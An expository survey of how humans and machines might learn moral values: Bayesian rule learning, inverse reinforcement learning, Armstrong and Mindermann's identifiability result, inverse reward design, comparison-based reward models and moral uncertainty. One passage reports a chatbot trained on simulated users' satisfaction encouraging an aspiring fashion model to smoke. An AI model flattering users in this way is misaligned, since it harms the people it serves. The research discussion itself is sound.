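Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn to expect rules to be act-based. An act-based rule forbids causing an outcome but doesn't forbid allowing it to happen, and most rules that people encounter are of this kind. From many such rules, people form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are usually like, which then serves as their prior when they learn a new rule.

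In a simple model of how this could work, a learner starts by treating every possible share of act-based rules as equally likely. After she has learned n rules, of which k were act-based, her probability that the next will be act-based is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If her first 20 rules were all act-based, this is 21/22. She therefore begins the next rule with odds of 21 to 1 for the narrow reading, and a single example raises them to 42 to 1.

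If people learned their preference for act-based rules, different experience should change it. In the first of three studies, Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three act-based rules and others three consequence-based rules, which forbade allowing an outcome as well as causing it. All participants then learned a new rule from examples, and those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than one. The third study used laws, some of which applied only to deliberate acts and others of which imposed strict liability, so that people could break them by accident. After seeing strict-liability laws, participants were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

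So the preference can change, but the studies don't establish that it was originally learned, since experience could also modify an innate preference. It is slightly puzzling that the preference changes so easily. In the simple model, someone who has already met 20 act-based rules and then learns three consequence-based ones still gives the next rule only a 16 per cent chance of being consequence-based, and adults have met far more than 20 rules. Perhaps participants treated the experiment as a new setting with its own kind of rules, much as someone who moves abroad doesn't assume that the traffic laws are the same.

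### Inferring how much others matter

A rule against hurting people doesn't settle how much a person owes to her brother, a friend or a stranger when she can't help everyone. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how people might learn this. In their model, a person i scores an outcome by her own welfare R(i) and the welfare R(j) of everybody else:

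U(i) = (1 − g) R(i) + g Σⱼ v(i, j) R(j)

Here g, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about others in general, and v(i, j) is how much she cares about j in particular. Nobody could learn a separate v for every person alive, so the model derives it from a few principles:

v(i, j) = f(i, j) + Σₚ w(p) r(p, i, j)

Each r is 1 if a certain relationship holds between i and j, and 0 otherwise. The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, having a reciprocal relationship such as friendship, belonging to the same wider circle of cooperators, and simply being another person. Her moral theory consists of the weights w and a weight of 1 − g for herself. The term f stands for personal feelings that the principles don't explain, such as a child's attachment to her mother.

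Suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.15 to her group and 0.05 to all people. Her brother belongs to her group, so she values him at 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. If she loses 5 by helping him and he gains 12, helping is worth −2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.5 to her. With the same loss and gain, helping a stranger from another group is worth −2.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 12 = −2.2. Ben gives 0.5 to himself and 0.5 to all people, so helping is worth 0.5 to him in both cases.

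The learner sees only what Anna and Ben do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume noisily rational choice, which means that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the option's value:

P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

With β at 5, as in the paper's simulations, Anna and Ben would each help a brother with a probability of about 0.92, so seeing this doesn't help the learner tell their moral theories apart. Ben would help a stranger with the same probability, but Anna would do so only about once in 60,000 opportunities, so a single act of help to a stranger is almost conclusive evidence for Ben's theory.

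The inference is hierarchical, which means that it works on two levels at once. The learner assumes that the weights of people in a group vary around a group average, and she infers that average together with each person's weights:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | group average) × P(group average)

After seeing several of Anna's neighbours put family first, she would expect the same of a neighbour she has just met. She also has to infer who is friends with whom, because she can't observe this directly.

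Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups, where the learner mostly saw her own family and group. She soon inferred their weights fairly accurately but remained unsure about the other group. No two decisions were the same, so copying past behaviour would not have been enough. But the results they show come after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed decisions, so the simulation demonstrates learning from varied examples better than it demonstrates learning from a few.

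### Adopting and revising moral weights

Knowing what other people value does not make a child value it too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore added two ways in which a learner L could set her own weights. In external alignment, she moves them towards the weights of people she values, by maximising

−Σᵢ v(L, i) Σₚ [w(L, p) − w(i, p)]²

Suppose a learner values her mother at 0.8 and her aunt at 0.2. Her mother gives kin a weight of 0.6, and her aunt gives them 0.1. The best weight for the learner is the average of theirs, weighted by how much she values each woman, which is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Her new weights may lead her to value other people, whose weights then influence hers.

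In internal alignment, she reduces the gap between how much she values people and how much her principles tell her to, by maximising

−Σᵢ [v(L, i) − Σₚ w(L, p) r(p, L, i)]²

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, a man escaping from slavery, although the morality Huck has learned gives Jim almost no weight. Huck can make his morality consistent with this attachment by giving more weight to all people, including many he has never met.

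In simulations over several generations, the second mechanism could change a society. Everyone began by favouring kin and their own group. When 25 per cent of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. At 5 per cent, there was little change. If people instead formed attachments to those they met most often, who were mostly from their own group, the change took about ten generations at 25 per cent. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change, whatever percentage of people formed attachments.

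The model also predicts a "moral ratchet". In a society that was already impartial, people who became attached to more members of their own groups did not become more parochial, because they already valued those members on principle. Hatred could reverse this progress, though, because a learner who came to hate one member of another group gave less weight to everyone outside her own.

These are consequences of the equations, and the simulations included no data from real people. The direction of change also depends on what the model holds fixed. Huck's feelings stay the same while his principles adjust, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention that a real person might instead stop caring about Jim or decide that Jim is an exception. The rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people gives some support to their choice to hold feelings fixed. May thinks this change happened partly because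 people discovered that relatives and friends they already loved were gay. He points out that this is very different from inferring a rule's scope from examples. These people noticed a conflict between views they already held, without needing new examples of violations.

### What the learner needs beforehand

These accounts assume that the learner already has a set of possible rules to choose from. The watching child can compare "do not hurt" with "do not allow hurt" only if she already has concepts of a person, an action and a cause. She also has to reject other rules that fit the examples. A rule against exactly hitting, biting and pushing covers only 3 kinds of case, so under the size principle its likelihood is (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times that of the rule against hurting, although it would permit kicking. A prior against such arbitrary lists avoids the problem, but then the prior explains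 some of the learning that the theory attributes to the evidence.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that their learner starts with all the principles and infers only how much weight to give each. They leave open whether people are born with the principles or learn them. They add that a machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, but one with too much could not represent the variety of human morality.

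The size principle also requires examples to be drawn at random from the cases the rule covers. A real teacher reacts to what she notices, and hitting is much easier to notice than standing by. Suppose each kind of standing by is only a tenth as likely to draw a comment as each kind of hurting. The broad rule then effectively covers 4.4 kinds of case instead of 8, so the three examples favour the narrow rule by only (4.4/4)³, or about 1.3 to 1, rather than the 8 to 1 that a child who ignored this would infer.

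People make assumptions about how their teachers choose what to say. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book with only two rules for mice, neither of which mentioned the green barn. If the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, participants thought the green barn was off limits, rating a visit 1.9 out of 6 for permissibility. If the rules forbade the red and yellow barns, the rating was 5.7. The inference makes sense if whoever wrote the rules knew them all and stated them as informatively as possible.

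Whether people assume that an unmentioned act is permitted depends on the case. *Unspoken Rules* (2018), an earlier study with the same design, found that people were less willing to assume this if the act might cause harm. And when Stegall and colleagues said that mice must visit two of the barns, adults tended to think that the green barn was not forbidden, while children aged four to six thought that it was. A teacher may therefore teach the wrong rule by relying on a child to infer what is left unsaid as an adult would.

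Finally, the teachers must be mostly right about what breaks the rule. Random mistakes do limited damage if the learner allows for them. Suppose one comment in ten is a mistake, directed at a kind of case picked at random from sixteen. After ten rebukes for hurting and one for standing by, the narrow rule is still about 41 times as probable as the broad one. With only three rebukes for hurting and one for standing by, the broad rule would be about 2.6 times as probable as the narrow one.

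Shared mistakes are much worse, because more examples only make the learner more confident. Partington and colleagues cite an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A child who heard adults condemn only thefts from other Mbuti would infer this rule by faultless reasoning. May raises this objection against Nichols, whose learners rely mostly on what parents or society call a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. He also doubts that statements are enough even for learning the local rules. Parents who tell children not to lie seldom list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are acceptable partly because nobody punishes these lies and being told one hardly hurts.

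### Can this kind of learning track moral reasons?

In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) defends the more ambitious view that moral learning needs a standard of success, because learning is a "success term" and nobody can learn something false. He takes this standard from features that competing moral theories share. Moral thinking aims to be impartial, general and consistent, does not appeal to special authority, guides thought and action, and treats harm and benefit to anyone affected as directly relevant. A researcher can study whether people come to think this way without first deciding which moral theory is true.

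Railton argues that general learning mechanisms can produce such thinking. Rats build a map of a maze that does not depend on where they are standing. While they rest, their brain activity replays routes through the maze and begins to construct short cuts they have never taken. Railton thinks people build similar models of their social world, including what an act would be like for someone else. He cites evidence that infants already evaluate agents and actions from a standpoint other than their own. If so, a child can learn about hitting by simulating how it feels to be hit, as well as from the teacher's comments. A Mbuti child could likewise work out that theft harms a villager, whatever her elders say. Railton therefore believes that moral learning can be substantially independent of a community's norms and needs no innate moral faculty. He adds that an innate rule would not be valid just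 because it was innate.

This is a promising answer to the problem of bad teachers, but an accurate model isn't enough, since a skilled bully also knows what will hurt. Railton follows David Hume in holding that people who imagine others' suffering tend to disapprove of its causes, and the learner brings that tendency to the evidence. His criteria also don't settle most disputes, since two people could be impartial, consistent and concerned about harm and still disagree about the footbridge case.

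A different objection is that a person can know what a rule covers without having any reason to obey it. Partington's participants inferred which islanders were not allowed to wear ribbons, although there is nothing wrong with wearing one. *Learning social rules* argues that moral rules should not be arbitrary in this way, and that understanding one means asking what it is for. Someone who knows why the formula for the area of a parallelogram works can tell where else it applies. Asking what a rule is for also lets people improve the rules they are taught, rather than only learn them. For example, someone who asks what the right to vote is for will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men but not to women.

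This kind of reflection can lead away from the rule the examples support. If the nursery's rule exists to prevent pain, the watching child has a reason to fetch the teacher when someone else is being hit, although the size principle implies that she may stand by. Nichols can reply that narrow rules also have a purpose. May reports that Nichols thinks act-based rules serve human aims better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. That may be a good reason for a nursery to adopt the narrow rule, but a child who inferred the rule from three scoldings has not learned that reason.

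## Can values be recovered from what people do?

A nursery teacher who says "that's against the rules" gives a child direct evidence about a rule. But people act on their values far more often than they state them, so a machine that could learn from conduct alone would have much more evidence. Designers also wouldn't have to write a reward, which AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out is extremely hard for goals such as always speaking politely. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour a reward that would have produced it.

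### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person under observation behaves optimally, and characterised all the reward functions that would make her behaviour optimal. A reward function R qualifies if, in every state s, the action π(s) that she takes is worth at least as much in the long run as any alternative:

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a) for every action a

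Suppose the householder finds a wallet in the street and returns it to its owner. A reward of 2 for returning it and 0 for keeping it satisfies the condition, and so does a reward of 100 for returning it and 99 for keeping it. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies it, because every action then has the same long-run value and the inequality allows ties. But this reward function would fit equally well if she had kept the wallet or done anything else.

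Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals, for instance by maximising the total gap between her action and the next best one:

Σₛ [ Q_R(s, π(s)) − max Q_R(s, a) ], where the maximum is over actions other than π(s)

Rewards need a limit on their size, or the gap between them could grow for ever. If they must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives 1 for returning the wallet and −1 for keeping it. The method rules out the zero reward, and a computer can find the answer efficiently. But it is a heuristic, and it would infer the same rewards for a woman who slightly preferred to return the wallet and one who would be horrified to keep it.

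### Giving each reward a probability

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to justify a single answer. Their method gives each possible reward function a probability. Like the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, it assumes noisily rational choice:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Here Q* is the action's long-run value if the person acts optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably she chooses well. The method multiplies these likelihoods across all her observed actions and then applies Bayes' rule.

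Take two hypotheses about the householder. Under honesty, returning the wallet is worth 2 to her and keeping it is worth 0. Under selfishness, returning it is worth 0 and keeping it is worth 1. With α at 1, the probability that she returns it is

- under honesty, e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88
- under selfishness, e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

If the robot starts with equal priors and sees her return the wallet, the posterior for honesty is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A second returned wallet would raise it to about 0.91.

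The size of the update depends heavily on α. If the robot assumes that people choose very reliably, with α at 3, a single returned wallet raises the probability of honesty to 0.95. With α at 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.54, because people who choose almost at random reveal little by their choices.

Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Bayesian inference. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, their answer is the single most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir showed that averaging over all the reward functions is a better way to choose a policy, because the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest average loss. In the example, the mean reward is about 1.53 for returning a wallet and 0.23 for keeping it, so the robot would return it.

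They tested the Bayesian method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The "experts" were simulated agents that behaved reasonably well but not perfectly, such as a Q-learner stopped before it had finished learning. The Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's method did.

A related method based on noisy rationality has usefully predicted real people's choices. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assumed that the probability of a whole route rises exponentially with its reward, and applied this to records of taxi drivers' journeys. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the route the driver took. A model that applied noisy rationality to each turn separately matched 77.3 per cent, and one based only on expected travel time matched 72.4 per cent.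 However, a model can predict choices well without explaining them correctly. For example, a driver who avoids a street because of its potholes takes the same route as one who avoids it because her former husband lives there.

### Other reasons for returning a wallet

Suppose the robot adds a third hypothesis, that the householder is selfish but afraid of being seen. Keeping the wallet is worth 1 to her and being caught is worth −3, so when somebody is watching, keeping it is worth −2 and returning it is worth 0. The probability that she returns it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²), or 0.88, the same as if she were honest. With equal priors on all three hypotheses, honesty and fear each have a probability of 0.43 after she returns one wallet in front of a witness. A thousand more wallets returned in front of witnesses would still leave the two equally probable.

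Seeing what she does when she thinks she is alone would help distinguish honesty from fear. An honest woman would still return the wallet with probability 0.88, while the fearful one would do so with probability 0.27. Different situations can therefore resolve this ambiguity in principle, but the robot may have trouble creating the right one because it is itself watching her through a camera.

A wrong model of how she makes mistakes is harder to correct. Suppose she wants to return lost property but is very forgetful, and she forgets to return ten wallets in a row. Under noisy rationality, each kept wallet is about 6 times as likely if she is selfish as if she is honest. The model treats the ten lapses as independent, so together they favour selfishness by about 75 million to 1. The robot would become almost certain that she is selfish, which is false, and more evidence of the same kind would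 make it more certain.

Finally, consider a woman whose values are the reverse of honest ones, so that returning a wallet is worth −2 to her and keeping it is worth 0. She is also irrational, and reliably picks whichever option is worse by her own standard. Her probability of returning the wallet is again 0.88. Unlike fear of being seen, this hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as honesty in every situation, whether or not she is watched, so no observation of her behaviour could distinguish it from honesty.

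### Why simplicity does not settle it

It is hard to say what rules out this last case, though it may seem too silly to worry about. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner, which represents all her rationality, biases and limitations, turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. Someone who watches her can learn π but has to guess which p and R produced it.

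Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and some planner produces a person's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a robot acting for her must return or keep a wallet, each option is worth between −1 and 1 to her, and the robot knows nothing about which she prefers. If it always returns the wallet, it may lose her 2 points compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum. They apply an earlier theorem showing that no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

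The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations then turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She has no preferences, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she values is doing exactly what she does.
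- She values the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Any program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short addition to produce her policy, by applying the planner to the reward. Another short addition turns the policy into one of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. A robot that accepted the second explanation would help her repeat all her mistakes, and one that accepted the third would try to thwart her.

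The same reasoning applies to the woman with reversed values. Adding a few symbols to a program for a sensible pair (p, R) can reverse both the planner and the reward, giving (−p, −R). The two pairs produce the same behaviour and have nearly the same complexity.

The word "nearly" matters here because, under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability. A difference of only ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. The theorem does not establish which pair would be shorter, so it shows only that simplicity cannot be relied on to favour the sensible explanation, not that it never does.

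Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation must be much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with the messiness of human bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for the same goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. A sensible division of behaviour into values and mistakes therefore seems to contain a lot of information that is not in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, and philosophers' long failure to find a simple recipe is some evidence for it.

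### How wrong may the model be?

Nobody expects a model of human choice to be exactly right, so it matters how much error the model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models to tolerate error in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

If the robot only needs to know what is best, it can assume noisy rationality even when the person's probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. The inferred reward will still have the right optimal policy if, in every state, she sometimes tries every option but takes the best one most often. In a single choice, for example, the robot infers each option's value from the logarithm of its probability, so the most frequent option gets the highest value. The forgetful householder doesn't meet this condition, because what she does most often is not what she wants.

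Much less error is tolerable if the robot must also compare options that are not the best. Suppose the householder values returning a wallet at 2, handing it to the police at 1.9 and keeping it at 0, but does these things with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. With α at 1, the robot infers that returning the wallet is worth 1.39 more than keeping it, and that handing it to the police is worth only 0.51 more than keeping it. It will then prefer an even chance of returning the wallet or keeping it, worth 0.69, to handing it to the police for certain. By the householder's values, handing it to the police is much better, at 1.9 against 1 for the even chance.

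The standard models also infer values poorly when they assume the wrong discount rate. With the rewards and delays from the first wallet example, an impatient woman with a γ of 0.3 would leave the wallet and clean, although she values its return at 10. If the robot assumes that her γ is 0.9, it will calculate that the cleaning is worth 2.71 to her. It will then mistake her impatience for indifference and conclude that she values the return at no more than 2.71 / 0.81, or about 3.3.

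Skalse and Abate concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One reason is that small differences in behaviour can correspond to opposite preferences. A woman who returns wallets 50.1 per cent of the time and one who returns them 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically, but a noisily rational model assigns them opposite preferences. This mistake matters little if both women are close to indifferent, but a great deal if they care strongly and merely choose badly.

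### Are modest assumptions enough?

A defender of IRL can reply that people infer one another's values every day and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

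Weak assumptions are enough to solve some of the worst problems. Almost nobody would dispute that people usually choose what they think is better, and assuming this rules out the woman with reversed values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that if the robot assumes a specific form of noisy choice, it can recover the reward, up to a constant, by seeing the same person act under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments.

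But that result assumes that the model of choice is correct, and for the forgetful householder it isn't. A robot that assumes only that people usually choose what they think better cannot tell whether ten kept wallets are evidence of dishonesty or of a bad memory. It also needs to know something about human memory. Psychology can supply some of this knowledge, and researchers have built models that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. Learning how people err is a large scientific task, but it is possible in principle.

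Other assumptions are not purely scientific. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of someone who smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine with a perfect model of his beliefs and desires would still have to decide whether to help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts. The reply therefore seems right about excluding absurd explanations and about many everyday preferences. It is much less convincing for weakness of will, addiction and temptation, which matter a great deal in ethics, because people disagree about which part of someone's conduct in these cases expresses her values.

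### Values that behaviour never shows

Even perfect inference from behaviour would miss some of people's values, because people have attitudes to events that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. A machine that could influence many things would need to know such attitudes.

His solution is to infer values from other values. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. A simple IRL method might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If having flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 0.3 to 0.1, then being vaccinated is worth (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2. If she later discovers that she is immune, its value falls to zero. A robot that had learned why she values vaccination would then cancel her appointment,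 while one that had learned only that she finds it rewarding would not. The first robot could also predict that she would value washing her hands.

This is a sensible account of how people predict the wishes of strangers, but it makes the inference harder because the robot must learn her beliefs about causes as well as her values. De Font-Reaulx proposes a way to compute such values but reports no experiments.

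### A written reward as evidence

A robot's designer also reveals something about her values when she writes a reward function. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what she meant, not as a definition of it. They assumed that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

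P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Suppose the designer rewards the robot with 10 points for each wallet it returns. She may care only about returned wallets (hypothesis A), or she may also think that taking a wallet from a coat does 20 points' worth of harm (hypothesis B). Suppose also that she could have written a longer reward that penalised taking wallets from coats as well.

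If the house where she tested the robot had no coats, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour. She was then equally likely to write the short one under A and B, so the robot learns nothing about coats from it. If the house was full of coats, the short reward would have made the robot take a wallet and give it back, which is worth 10 under A and −10 under B. The longer reward would have made it clean, which is worth about 3 under both. With β at 0.1, she would write the short reward with probability 0.67 under A and 0.21 under B, so her not mentioning coats is evidence that she doesn't mind.

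A robot that never saw a coat in training therefore has a reason to be careful when it meets one, especially if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the original experiments, a simulated agent encountered lava, terrain its designer had not considered. An agent that took the written reward literally would cross the lava, while a cautious agent that used inverse reward design tended to go around it. Like other Bayesian methods, inverse reward design fails if the right hypothesis is not among those the robot can consider, for instance because the robot has no concept of ownership.

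### Learning from comparisons

Watching someone choose the best option doesn't show how she ranks the others. If the householder always returns wallets, the robot never finds out whether she would sooner see one handed to the police or kept. It could ask her to compare the two. The usual model for such answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952. If R(x) and R(y) are the rewards of two options, the probability that she prefers x is

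P(x ≻ y) = exp R(x) / (exp R(x) + exp R(y))

In this model of noisily rational choice between two options, a person picks x 73 per cent of the time if x is worth 1 more than y. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change how often she picks each one, so her choices reveal only the difference between the rewards.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a neural network called a reward model, and then trained agents to maximise its output. Developers of language models adopted the same approach. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and adjust the reward model until its scores give high probability to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

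The formula treats disagreement as noise. Suppose 70 per cent of people always prefer one answer to a question about euthanasia, and 30 per cent always prefer another. The fitted difference in reward between the two answers is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. It would be the same if everybody preferred the first answer but chose the other by mistake 30 per cent of the time. A language model that maximises this reward will give the majority's answer to everyone.

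Comparisons also record what people approve of when they see an answer, usually without seeing its consequences. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, the chatbot that encouraged an aspiring fashion model to smoke had learned from the satisfaction of simulated users, and fitting their reactions more closely would have made it worse.

### Three methods for ethics

Several groups have adapted these techniques to moral norms in particular.

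Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to teach an agent a norm in the video game Pac-Man, where the player can earn points by eating ghosts. They treated eating ghosts as wrong and inferred a reward from demonstrations that avoided it. They then trained one policy on this reward and another on the game's own points. A third component, the orchestrator, learned which policy to follow at each step. The agent could play well, stay within the demonstrated limits, or mix the two aims, and observers could see which policy it was following at any moment. However, IRL supplied only the norm against eating ghosts, so somebody still had to decide how much that norm mattered compared with the score.

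MORAL, which Peschl and three colleagues published in 2022, learns the weights too. It first infers a separate reward function from each of several demonstrators, who may follow different norms. It then shows a person pairs of behaviours and uses her preferences to update its probabilities about how to weight the rewards. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels and help people in the street, and it considers two hypotheses about the weights. The first is 0.8 for deliveries and 0.2 for helping, and the second is the reverse. The robot shows her one run with five deliveries and one person helped, and another with two deliveries and three people helped. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that she prefers the second run is 0.12 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.73 if the second is. If she does prefer it, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.86 after this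 one comparison.

MORAL selects the questions expected to be most informative, so it needs fewer of them. Peschl and colleagues tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks with conflicting norms, where it could adjust one agent to a range of preferences. A program answered the questions, so the tests did not show how well the method works with people who hesitate or change their minds.

The most recent of the three methods is meant to describe people's values in words they would recognise. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of named values and divide the learning into two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of behaviours and state how much better one is according to a single value, which produces a reward function for each value. In the second,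 IRL infers from a person's behaviour how much weight she gives each value. The weighted sum of these reward functions resembles the one in ethical embedding, but the weights come from behaviour rather than from a calculation of what would guarantee ethical conduct.

Suppose a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about time.

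The first test simulated firefighters who had to balance professionalism (good practice and proper equipment) against proximity (saving as many people as possible whatever the danger). After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the method recovered the weights the firefighters gave the two values to within about 0.002. It also predicted which of two random behaviours they would prefer more than 99 per cent of the time.

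The second test used a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments, and simulated drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method copied their choice of routes perfectly, but it did not always recover their values:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
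| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The first driver did not care about sustainability, but the method gave it 15 per cent of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads on this map also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. This is the old problem of degeneracy. It did little harm on this map, but it would matter if the roads changed. For example, the driver would switch to a new route that was 1 unit faster and equally comfortable but used 4 units more fuel, even though it would rank below the old route under the inferred weights.

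These conditions favoured the method. The simulated agents actually maximised a weighted sum of the listed values, the comparisons came from the true reward functions, and in the second stage the learner had each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone agrees about what each value means and disagrees only about its importance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in a multicultural society, and that they have not yet tested the method on real people making sequences of decisions.

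### What people do, approve of and ought to do

Suppose the householder keeps the cash from most wallets she finds, but always prefers returning it when the robot asks her to compare the two. IRL would assign a higher reward to keeping the money, while a reward model trained on her answers would assign a higher reward to returning it. More data of either kind would only strengthen the disagreement.

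Neither her actions nor her answers are always the better guide to her values. If she acts out of weakness and regrets it, her answers are closer to what she values. If she tells the robot what sounds respectable, her actions are better evidence. To decide between them, the robot needs a view about which of her statements are sincere and which of her actions are mistakes. This requires normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, now about her words as well as her actions. A robot that learns from both sources can at least notice when they disagree.

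Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The comparison is apt, but it covers only what the householder wants. Even with a perfect model of her planning, we would still not know whether her wants are a guide to what is right. Correcting her false beliefs would not settle that either. The smoker might quit if he knew the risks, but someone who knows exactly how much a guest will miss the money may still want to keep it.

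## How should an agent act while it is unsure what is right?

A robot that is unsure what is right still has to do something with the wallet. Abel and colleagues proposed treating the right standard as a hidden part of the state in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They assume there is one true ethical utility function, which scores how good outcomes are by the standard the designers want the agent to follow.

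### One set of probabilities for facts and ethics

A POMDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP. One is a set of possible observations, and the other is the probability of each observation, given the agent's action and the state that results. The agent has a probability b(s) for each hidden state, and it values a policy π by averaging over them:

V(π) = Σₛ b(s) V_π(s)

Since each hidden state includes both the facts and the ethical utility function, evidence about one can be evidence about the other. Suppose the robot finds a wallet and doesn't know whether it belongs to a guest or to the householder, or whether the right standard in this house is prompt return or discretion. The four combinations are equally probable. The householder then calls out, "Leave it there." She would say this with probability 0.1 if the wallet is a guest's and the standard is prompt return, and with probability 0.9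 in the other three cases. The probability of prompt return falls from 0.5 to 0.36. If the robot then opens the wallet and finds the guest's driving licence, the probability falls to 0.1. The licence alone is no evidence about ethics, but it rules out the possibility that she said to leave the wallet because it was hers. An agent that tracked moral and factual uncertainty separately would miss this second update.

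Abel and colleagues don't specify where the observations come from. They could come from demonstrations, through Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, or from feedback or ordinary language. The agent's objective stays the same, and only its estimate of that objective changes. The agent therefore can't make its goal easier by avoiding information, unlike some agents that Armstrong considered in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

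### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues tried their approach on Armstrong's Cake or Death problem. In this problem, an agent thinks that baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be right. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who always truthfully says which is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the agent can still act afterwards.

| Policy | If baking is right | If killing is right | Expected value |
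|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

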